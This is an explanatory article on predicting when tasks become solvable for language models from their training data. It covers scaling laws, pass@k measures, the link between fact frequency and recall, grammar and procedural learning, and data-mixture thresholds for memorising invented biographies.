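# Predicting when a task becomes solvable for a language model from its training data

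## What does it mean to predict when a task becomes solvable?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, its training corpus. The same training also enables it to do things that nobody programmed into it, such as translating, solving equations or finding faults in software. Developers mostly discover what a new model can do by testing it, after paying for the training. Forecasting researchers try to predict these abilities beforehand. Two natural sources of evidence are the training data, which contain more material on some subjects than on others, and how easily a person or a program can check an answer in the domain.

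### How developers train a model

Pretraining is the first stage of training, and it takes most of the computation and supplies most of the model's knowledge. Developers start with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six openly documented models, reports that the largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens drawn from web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and many languages.

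Mid-training keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. After pretraining, the K2-Horizon flagship was trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with more long documents, reasoning, code and instructions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a much shorter stage of 100 billion tokens, after up to 5.9 trillion of pretraining, though it counts the training on long documents separately. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out. Mid-training is small compared with pretraining, but its text often resembles the tasks on which people later test the model, so a forecaster who counts only the pretraining corpus can miss the most relevant material.

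In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems instead of imitating text. An automatic check accepts or rejects each answer, and the algorithm makes the behaviour that led to accepted answers more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the known solution and 0 otherwise. In other projects, the check may run a program's tests or inspect what an agent has done in a simulated workplace. Developers often add supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good demonstrations, before or after the reinforcement learning.

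### Loss, computation and the scaling law

The data mixture is the share of the corpus that comes from each source or subject. If a tenth of a 10-trillion-token corpus is code, the mixing ratio of code is 0.1 and the model is trained on a trillion tokens of code. With the corpus size fixed, more code means less of something else.

Validation loss measures how well the model predicts text it was not trained on, and a lower loss means better predictions. It is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8%, and a loss of 2.0 to about 14%.

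Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOPs, or individual arithmetic operations. A common approximation of the total is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs by this rule.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to their losses:

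$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

This is the basic scaling law. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. *A*/*N*ᵃ is the added loss from using a model of finite size *N*, and *B*/*D*ᵇ is the added loss from training it on a finite amount of text *D*. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are fitted constants.

The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and traced the error to rounding and to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. Their fit is *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *a* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *b* = 0.3658. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, it gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.36, or about 2.53. For Chinchilla, it gives 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08,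 or about 1.97. Chinchilla takes nearly 5,000 times as much computation to train, and its predicted loss is roughly half a point lower. Doubling its training data would lower the loss by less than 0.02.

The formula is a good approximation, but it treats model size and data as if they acted independently. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this causes errors when the two are badly out of balance, as when a small model is trained for very long. In two collections of training runs, the formula missed by about 0.8% on average within the range of the fit, but by 2.5% and 5.2% on the largest runs held back for testing. Adding one constant, an exponent on the sum of the two penalties, cut the 5.2% error to 0.7% but the 2.5% error only to 2.3%.

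A more serious limitation here is that the formula has no term for the content of the data. *D* is the number of tokens, whether they come from cookery forums or algebra textbooks. The data mixture affects the formula only through its constants, so a new mixture requires a new fit or a different kind of formula.

### What counts as solved

Suppose a task consists of 100 questions, each of which requires finding the earliest possible arrival at a distant station from several pages of railway timetables. Each answer is a clock time, so guessing rarely works. A developer has trained four models from the same family, each on 20 tokens of text per parameter. All the scores in this example are invented.

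| Parameters | Training FLOPs | Right at first attempt | Right at first attempt, with five worked examples in the prompt | Right at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2% | 5% | 27% |
| 4 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 11% | 20% | 55% |
| 16 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 38% | 54% | 80% |
| 64 billion | 4.9 × 10²³ | 72% | 91% | 97% |

If "solvable" means that the model answers half the questions correctly at least once in 100 attempts, the task becomes solvable at 4 billion parameters. If it means answering half correctly on the first attempt, the task becomes solvable at 16 billion parameters with worked examples and 64 billion without them. If it means answering 90% correctly on the first attempt without examples, no model in the family can solve the task. Changing only the definition can therefore move the threshold from 4 to 64 billion parameters, a 256-fold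 increase in computation.

These measures are usually called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Suppose the 16-billion model gets 40 of the questions right nine times in ten, another 40 one time in twenty, and the remaining 20 never. Its pass@1 is then 38%. Over 100 attempts it will almost certainly answer each of the 40 harder questions correctly at least once, so its pass@100 is about 80%. Worked examples that raised its success rate on those harder questions from 5% to 45% would lift pass@1 to 54% but leave pass@100 at about 80%.

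The right measure depends on the use. A passenger asking which connection to take wants pass@1 close to 100%. Someone searching for a mathematical proof can tolerate 99 failures if a program picks out the one success, which is one reason to suppose that tasks with checkable answers become solvable first. Guessing also scores better at high values of *k*. On a question with four options, random choice scores 25% at pass@1 and practically 100% at pass@100.

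The choice of measure can also reverse a practical conclusion. In the larger of the chess models that Shen and colleagues trained, reinforcement learning steadily raised pass@1 while pass@16 stayed nearly flat. The extra training was worthwhile judged by pass@1, but judged by pass@16, the computation would often have been more useful in pretraining.

### Three meanings of "when"

"When" can refer to a step within one training run, where a step is one update of the model's parameters. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and anyone who has them can look for the first one that passes a test. "When" can also refer to scale, meaning the size of the smallest model that succeeds among models trained in the same way. Researchers use the term "emergence point" for the first step or scale at which performance passes a fixed threshold. The term need not imply a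 sudden jump, and whether such jumps occur is a separate dispute.

The effect of training step depends on model size. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) followed models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters through training on the same data. After about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, accuracy began to correlate with how often a task's terms occurred in the training text, but only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Smaller models largely lacked this pattern even at the end of training. Step counts are also of little use for comparing different runs. In Pythia, 65,000 steps is about 136 billion tokens, and training on them took more than four times as many FLOPs for the 12-billion-parameter model as for the 2.8-billion one.

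The third meaning is the calendar date, which is what a government or an employer usually wants to know. The date depends on factors outside any training run: who will pay for a model of the required scale, when the chips will be available, and how much better methods will have reduced the required scale by then. Forecasters account for better methods by using effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in methods and data. A forecast of the training step gives very short notice, since the larger Olmo 3 model took only about 56 days to go from the start of training to the evaluation of its reasoning version.

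### The chain from data to date

A forecast that began with the contents of a corpus and ended with a date would have to establish four things in turn:

1. what loss a model of a given size will reach on a given data mixture;
2. what accuracy on the task goes with that loss;
3. how far reinforcement learning will raise the accuracy that pretraining and mid-training have produced;
4. when somebody will train a model at the scale this requires.

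Research covers these links separately, or at most two at a time, and none of the work described here predicts the date when a task becomes solvable. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory, describes "data mixing laws" that use small experiments to predict validation loss from each source's share of the data. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicts loss from the mixture, and then benchmark accuracy from the loss, for a model of a stated size. *K2-Horizon* used predictions of this kind to choose its data mix by the benchmark scores expected at full scale, and included more web text as a result. Shen and colleagues found that pretraining loss predicts how well a model plays after reinforcement learning, and saw a similar pattern in a small mathematical model. But they varied the amount of training, not the mixture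 of subjects, and they describe research on reinforcement learning as largely separate from research on pretraining.

Joining the links is harder than the list suggests, because errors grow from one link to the next. At Chinchilla's size, a 1% error in the predicted loss is about 0.02, and by the corrected formula a developer would need roughly twice the computation to lower the loss by that much. So a loss forecast that is accurate to within 1% can still be wrong by a factor of two about the scale a task requires, before counting any errors in predicting accuracy, the effects of reinforcement learning or dates.

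### Who can see the training data

People outside the leading laboratories face a more basic obstacle, because developers seldom disclose what is in the training corpus. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure criteria and found that training data was among the topics on which they were most opaque. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may reflect revised criteria and newly included companies, but most of the companies scored in both years also did worse.

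Even models with published parameters often have poorly documented training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 model releases. Of the 27 that came with open parameters but little else, 23 stated the size of the training corpus, but none of the 27 adequately described its composition by subject. Documentation often becomes less detailed over time. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and the share of each, while later ones give only broad categories. Outsiders can therefore find *D* for many models but have little idea what the tokens were about.

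A few projects publish everything, and most of what researchers know about the link between training data and ability comes from them. EleutherAI, a research group, trained Pythia on the Pile, a public English corpus. Biderman and colleagues released 16 models, eight sizes trained on the original corpus and eight on a version without near-duplicates, with 154 checkpoints of each. Within each set, the models were trained on the same text in the same order, and software can reconstruct every batch. A researcher can therefore count how many times a fact had occurred by step 65,000 and test whether the model could state it at that point. Researchers can also test causes by changing the data and retraining. The Pythia team retrained models over the last 7% and 21% of the run with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and measured less gender bias on a targeted test.

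OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, does the same at a larger scale with its corpus Dolma. The third generation has models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Ettinger and colleagues released the checkpoints and data from every stage, particularly to support research on reinforcement learning. Most open studies of reinforcement learning start from models with undisclosed pretraining data, so an apparent gain may come from test questions that were already in that data. The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also releases all its training data, and the *K2-Horizon* release includes 380 checkpoints and four models that share one corpus of 22 trillion tokens, over 70 times as many as the Pythia models were trained on. However, that corpus is harder to interpret than the Pile. Close to half of it may be synthetic, since the team generated about 10 trillion tokens for pretraining, and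 it is hard to tell from a label such as "web" or "mathematics" which skills a model could learn from machine-written text.

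## Do models do better on what appears more often in their training data?

Models mostly do better on facts that appear more often in their training data. A model is more likely to know where a poet was born if many of its training documents mention the poet together with the birthplace. For grammar and simple mathematical procedures, the number of times a particular word or problem appears matters much less, apparently because a model can learn the rule from other examples. Predicting ability from a corpus therefore requires choosing what to count, and researchers have tried counting several things.

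### Ways of counting relevant material

Counting a single term is the easiest method. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted every whole number of fewer than seven digits in the Pile, the corpus on which EleutherAI later trained Pythia. These counts mix unrelated uses, since 24 appears in dates, prices and page numbers as well as in multiplication. The researchers also counted numbers that appeared within five words of each other, which comes closer to measuring arithmetic but still includes much else.

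To estimate how often a fact appears in training data, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted documents that mention two particular people, places or things (entities). For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Their software took about three weeks on 128 processor cores to identify the entities in 2.1 terabytes of text. Of 300 matched documents they read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something useful, and the remaining 40% only mentioned both names.

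The pair count is imprecise, but it predicts accuracy much better than the count of either name alone. Single-name counts correlated with accuracy over the whole set of questions, but the correlation vanished among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. Single names seem to work as a measure only because famous names appear alongside more of everything else. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found a similar difference inside the models. For relations such as country to largest city, they tested whether a single linear transformation, used for every country, could replace the model's own internal calculation. How well this worked correlated at 0.82 with the pair count, but only at 0.66 with the count of the first name and 0.59 with that of the second. They counted pairs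 within the fixed-length sequences that the model reads. Counting within whole documents gives totals about 6% too high, because two names far apart in a long document may never appear in the same sequence.

Searching for a name is an unreliable way to count how often something appears in training data. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the American football team "the Bills" or just "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city and the animal. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labelled every mention of an entity in English Wikipedia, including pronouns, and trained 12 small models on the result. Over 97% of the passages retrieved with these labels were about the right entity, compared with 84% when searching for the exact name and 27% when adding known aliases and ignoring capital letters. Of the measures compared, which included each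 entity's Wikipedia page views, the number of passages mentioning both a question's subject and its answer best matched the models' accuracy.

Entity counts don't help with a question such as who said "I think, therefore I am", where the important part is a phrase. An n-gram count can cover phrases because it counts any run of *n* consecutive tokens. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti et al., 2025) indexed a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens and counted runs of one to five tokens from quiz questions and from the model's answers. But an n-gram count misses any rewording, and many five-token runs did not occur in the corpus at all. The counts were weak predictors of whether the model answered correctly. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, comparing the questions' n-gram counts would identify the one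 it got right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding counts to the model's own confidence raised the accuracy of the best error detector from 77.6% to 78.1% on one set of questions and from 64.2% to 73.3% on another, though the second result varied widely between runs.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on four corpora and found that models scored higher on a benchmark when their corpus's word frequencies were closer to the benchmark's. This result is mainly relevant to choosing a data mixture.

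### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

Razeghi and colleagues tested whether models that could solve arithmetic problems had learned arithmetic or were relying on familiar numbers. They asked GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, to multiply a number below 100 by a number up to 50. They ranked the first numbers by how often they appeared in the training data, then subtracted the model's accuracy on the least frequent tenth from its accuracy on the most frequent tenth. If the model had mastered multiplication, the difference should have been close to zero.

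With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 35.9% of the multiplication questions correctly, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most common numbers than on the rarest. It must therefore have been right at least 77.6% of the time on the most common numbers and at most 22.4% of the time on the rarest. On addition, it answered 88.2% correctly, and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rare numbers in this test appear on the order of millions of times in the Pile, GPT-J's training data.

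More worked examples raised accuracy, but often mainly on the common numbers. In converting minutes to seconds, going from 2 to 16 examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 25.5% to 58.4%, but widened the gap between common and rare numbers from 62.5 to 82.7 points. In converting decades to years, by contrast, the model got 99.6% right with eight examples and the gap disappeared, probably because the task only requires putting a zero on the end of the number.

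Razeghi and colleagues say explicitly that they are not making a causal claim. Round numbers such as 10 and 50 are common in text and also easy to multiply, so a model with a partial grasp of arithmetic would do better on them even if frequency had no effect of its own. To test whether frequency has an effect, someone would have to change how often the numbers appear in the training data and retrain the model.

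### Facts and the documents that state them

Kandpal and colleagues ran such an experiment, but they began with correlations. They asked two families of open models quiz questions from TriviaQA, without letting them look anything up. The largest model, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data held around 10 relevant documents per question, and more than 55% when it held around 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents.

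A relation like this is called log-linear, because accuracy plotted against the logarithm of the count makes a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b \log_{10} n$$

Here *n* is the number of relevant documents, *b* is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in *n*, and *a* is a constant. Suppose *b* is 10 and a model answers 55% of questions correctly at the present count. Reaching 80% takes another 25 points, which requires 10^2.5, or about 316, times as many documents. A fact with 10,000 relevant documents would need about 3.2 million. Doubling the documents would add about 3 points.

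The answer depends heavily on the slope, *b*. If *b* is 12 instead of 10, the model needs 121 times as many documents, and if *b* is 8, it needs more than 1,300 times as many. A forecaster would have to know the slope very precisely to give a useful estimate of the data required. The line must also flatten eventually, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

The line compares different questions put to the same model, so it does not directly show what happens when someone adds documents about a given fact. Questions about obscure things might also be harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this on a second set of questions, Natural Questions, and found that the rare questions were not harder once the information was at hand. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and models showed roughly the same trend when the prompt included the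 right paragraph from Wikipedia.

The retraining experiment tested the cause more directly. The team took 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts and deleted all their relevant documents from a public web corpus, about 30% of the corpus. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the remainder and compared it with one trained on the full corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those that had few, which both models mostly got wrong.

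This is good evidence that the documents are a cause of the knowledge. It is weaker evidence for the slope, because the team deleted every relevant document it could identify, and nobody tested a tenfold reduction. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may account for part of the drop.

Larger models know more rare facts, but the 2022 trend across BLOOM models implied that matching human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters. That is nearly six million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so the extrapolation is a weak forecast. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews continuing failures on rare, specialised and culturally specific knowledge, even though average performance has improved with scale.

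When Kandpal and colleagues added three paragraphs from a simple Wikipedia search to the prompt, accuracy rose at every document count, especially for rare facts. Document counts are therefore much more useful for predicting what a model can recall unaided than what it can answer with access to search.

Frequency leaves much unexplained, even for unaided recall. Gottesman and colleagues followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training and found that it forgot some facts it had just seen more than a thousand times, but learned others it had seen ten times or fewer. Among very frequent facts, the ones it got right had more often appeared in passages that named both entities instead of using a pronoun or description. Models also handle some relations well with very little data. Merullo and colleagues found that OLMo-7B, given five examples in the prompt, named the right constellation for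 84% of stars, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the entire corpus. They leave open how the model does this.

### Objects in images

Models that connect images with text show the same log-linear pattern. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 test sets appear in five public collections of captioned images. Captions leave out much of what a picture shows and sometimes mention things that are not in it, so the team also ran an image-tagging program and counted a picture only if the concept appeared in both its caption and its tags. A concept that the tagger recognises badly will still get a wrong count.

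They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models. Ten were versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions, and 24 generated pictures from text. In both groups, performance on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of its count, across different architectures, model sizes and training sets. For the picture generators, however, the main results use a score for how attractive the image is, which only indirectly tests whether a model can draw a particular object.

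Udandarao and colleagues dispute the developers' description of CLIP as "zero-shot", meaning able to recognise categories for which it has had no specific training. The concepts in the tests were already in the training data, often in large numbers. Frequency still predicted performance when the team removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million and trained on the rest. Near-copies of the test pictures, which may be more numerous for common concepts, therefore cannot fully explain the link between frequency and performance.

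### Estimating frequency when the corpus is secret

Most of these counts required open training data, which few developers provide. When it isn't available, researchers can count in a public corpus instead. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for each TriviaQA question in five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the corpora. A fact that is rare in one large collection of web text is usually rare in the others. Public counts are therefore a reasonable guide to ordinary web data, though not to a developer's licensed or synthetic data. For the same reason, adding another web corpus does little for rare facts.

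Researchers can also use a model to estimate how often a name occurs in its training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to do this from how well linear transformations approximate the facts about the name. They fitted it on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, where 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when using only GPT-J's accuracy and confidence and 31% when always guessing the average. But the estimate for the constellation Boötes was 346 times too high, and the estimate for "Princess Diana" was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother but 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. For pairs of names, whose counts matter more for predicting accuracy, the method was overall hardly better than guessing the average when applied to OLMo.

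A third approach uses a measure from outside the training data as a stand-in for frequency within it. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) used the number of works on a topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of scholarly literature. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked the references against library databases, and another language model judged whether they were relevant. The team multiplied the two results to get a quality score between 0 and 1. The lead author co-founded the checking service, but in a comparison with human reviewers, the service never passed an invented reference as real.

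They fitted one formula to the 16 models of a standard "dense" design, which have 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and come from four families:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works in OpenAlex and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The formula gives these scores for the topics with the most and the fewest works:

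| Parameters | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The reasoning behind the curve is that a model stores more facts than it has separate directions for, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. Frequent repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less interference. The model recalls a fact when its signal is strong enough to stand out from the interference. Smith and colleagues say their data are consistent with this account but do not rule out others.

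Model size alone accounts for 42% of the variation in quality, and the full formula, which adds topic frequency, accounts for 60%. In the middle and upper parts of the range, individual scores typically differ from the prediction by about 0.2, so the formula describes averages better than it predicts one model's score on one topic. Models of equal size but different training scored up to 0.23 apart, which neither variable can explain.

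By these constants, a tenfold increase in model size has the same effect as a 1,600-fold increase in the number of works. That comparison probably understates the effect of repetition, because a hundred more papers on a topic mostly add new information rather than repeat an existing title. The test is also easier for large topics, since a model can name any ten of 1.2 million works on climate change but has only 32 to choose from on rural school dropout. This may explain some of the apparent effect of frequency.

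Another of their analyses avoids that difficulty by looking at which papers the models recalled. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B named correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Larger models seem to recall less-cited papers in addition to those that smaller models recall, as one would expect if frequently mentioned papers are easier to learn. This evidence is also observational, since nobody controlled how often each paper appeared in the training data.

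### Why the correlation depends on model size

An S-shaped curve is nearly flat at both ends, so frequency should make little difference to a very weak or very strong model. The Pythia models fit this at the lower end. Biderman and colleagues repeated the arithmetic and TriviaQA tests on them at many checkpoints, counting only the text each checkpoint had been trained on. Frequency began to matter nearly halfway through training, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters rarely answered correctly, even with 16 examples in the prompt. A model that fails on nearly everything cannot do much worse on rare items, so no correlation appears. On multiplication, the performance gap between common and rare numbers widened as training went on.

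The upper end looks similar. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had the highest average quality score in the references test, 0.847, and its quality had practically no correlation with topic frequency. Smith and colleagues attribute the lack of correlation to a ceiling effect. But the model scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout, so rare subjects can still be a problem even when the correlation over 24 topics is near zero. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic. The rounded constants above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far larger than the sizes of the models used to derive the formula.

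A forecaster needs to know a model's size to interpret a document count, because the same 100 documents may be too few for a small model but enough for a large one. Biderman and colleagues propose using document count and model size together to predict whether a model is likely to retain a given piece of information. Whether each model size has a definite minimum count is a separate question.

### Grammar and procedures

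How often a word appears in the training data barely predicts how well a model handles its grammar. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu, Sie and colleagues, 2020) tested three language models on pairs of sentences such as "The cat walks" and "The cat walk". It measured how strongly each model preferred the correct version, using several hundred nouns in ten kinds of sentence, with 500 samples for each noun in each kind. Noun frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation in performance. Nouns that occurred about 100 times in the corpus did no worse than nouns that occurred a million times.

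The likely reason is that all these nouns follow the same rule. A model trained on millions of sentences about cats and lawyers has already learned how English verbs agree with their subjects, so it only has to learn whether a new noun is singular or plural. When Yu and colleagues introduced an invented noun, "wug", the models learned its grammar from a handful of example sentences. The models did make more errors on some nouns than on others, and different models often had trouble with the same nouns, so something about how a word appears in text must matter. Yu and colleagues ruled out frequency but could not identify the cause.

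Mathematical reasoning may be closer to grammar than to facts. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of a particular answer would change if a document had carried slightly more or less weight in training. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations.

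They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. For the smaller model, these documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions, compared with 30% and zero for the larger model. They also found documents in the collection that answered individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents did not rank among the most influential. Some of the influential documents for factual questions gave the answer in Spanish or Portuguese, which a count of English phrases would miss.

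The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to do the calculation. Documents that gave the method for finding a slope, as a formula or as program code, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers, but this generally did not hold across different types of problem. So a useful count for slope problems would be the number of documents that demonstrate the method, whatever numbers they use.

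The main weakness of this study is that its 5 million documents were a small sample of the pretraining data. Highly influential documents containing the exact answers might lie outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for sums as simple as (7 − 4) × 7, and they point out that the influential documents they did find were plainly relevant. The study is also limited as a basis for forecasting because they chose tasks on which the models already scored at least 80%, so the results do not show how many demonstrations the models needed to acquire those skills.

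That choice may also explain why these results differ so much from those for GPT-J, which got most of its multiplication wrong and depended heavily on familiar numbers. Perhaps a model relies on particular examples until it has a dependable procedure, and the frequency of the numbers then stops mattering. GPT-J's performance on decades and years fits this explanation but supports it only weakly, because a model that gets everything right shows no gap between common and rare numbers, whatever method it uses.

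Training experiments give some evidence that skills can come from material with no obvious connection to the task. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, code or mathematics, and found that the later training went better in several domains. A count of documents about code or mathematics would not have included the abstract data.

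## Is there a minimum amount of data below which nothing is learned?

Some data mixtures do have such a minimum. A small language model can train on thousands of descriptions of an invented person, mixed with ordinary web text, and still be unable to state where that person was born. A larger model trained on the same mixture may learn the details of most such people. The minimum depends on the model's size and the rest of the data. It also depends more on a fact's share of the training text than on how many times the fact appears. The clearest evidence comes from artificial facts, and the minimum is much less sharp for real ones.

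### Invented biographies in web text

Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, created biographies of fictional people, with details such as birth date, university and employer chosen at random. A model cannot infer random details from anything else it has learned, so if it answers correctly far more often than chance, it must have memorised the biographies. The team mixed the biographies into web text, trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixtures, and tested how many details each model could recall.

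When the biographies' share of the training data was fixed, models below a critical size memorised very few biographies, while larger models memorised most of them. For a model of fixed size, recall stayed near zero until the biographies reached a critical share of the data, then rose rapidly. Gu and colleagues call these changes phase transitions, by analogy with water turning to ice at a particular temperature.

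To test whether the small models just needed more training, the team kept training a 70-million-parameter model at a mixing ratio of 0.2. After about 3,000 exposures to each biography, the model's recall was still close to zero. It might still have learned the biographies with more training, but most facts appear far fewer than 3,000 times in a real corpus.

The results for the largest models are weaker evidence. The 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on 2 billion tokens and the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 1 billion. Both amounts are less than one token per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The team also repeated few of the runs with different random starting points, so the exact position of each threshold is uncertain.

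### Training on facts alone

No such threshold appears when a model trains on nothing but facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, earlier trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on similar biographies, without web text. They measured in bits how much the models learned, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A biography in their data contains about 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

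When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the models could store about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their depth or width. With 100 appearances, they could store about 1. A well-trained model with 100 million parameters can therefore store about 4 million biographies. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the contents of English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

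The number of bits a model can store per parameter is not settled. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models and estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, measured on random data. Even at 2 bits per parameter, the 70-million-parameter model in the long training run could store 140 million bits. The 320,000 biographies in its training data contained roughly 15 million bits, so the model had enough capacity for them but used it for something else.

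Allen-Zhu and Li saw a milder version of this when they trained models on data in which only one-eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies. The rest was "junk", biographies drawn from 100 million other people, most of whom appeared no more than once. With 100 exposures to each useful biography, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they had without the junk. When the junk instead repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people, the models stored as much useful knowledge as they had without it, presumably because they learned those biographies quickly and had little left to learn from them.

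Longer training mostly reversed the damage in these experiments. After 300 exposures, the models stored a third as much as the undiluted models had after 100. After 1,000, they stored about three-quarters as much. Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model did not recover in this way after 3,000 exposures. The results probably differ because a model gains little from learning a random biography that appears once, so the junk did not interfere for long. Web text, by contrast, keeps repeating grammar, common phrases and well-known facts, so a small model never runs out of useful things to learn from it.

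### Why a mixture produces a threshold

Training lowers a model's average loss over the whole mixture. If the mixing ratio of the biographies is *r*, that average is

$$L = r\,L_{\text{bio}} + (1-r)\,L_{\text{web}}$$

A model of limited capacity reaches the lowest total by storing whatever reduces *L* most per unit of capacity. Gu and colleagues compare this to the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of objects that will fit in a small bag.

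Suppose the web text contains many patterns, each of which takes one unit of capacity to store. Storing the most useful pattern lowers the total loss by 100 points, the next by 50, the next by 33, and the *k*th by 100/*k*. The mixture also contains ten biographies, each of which takes one unit to store. Because they are all equally common, storing each one lowers the loss by the same 3.9 points.

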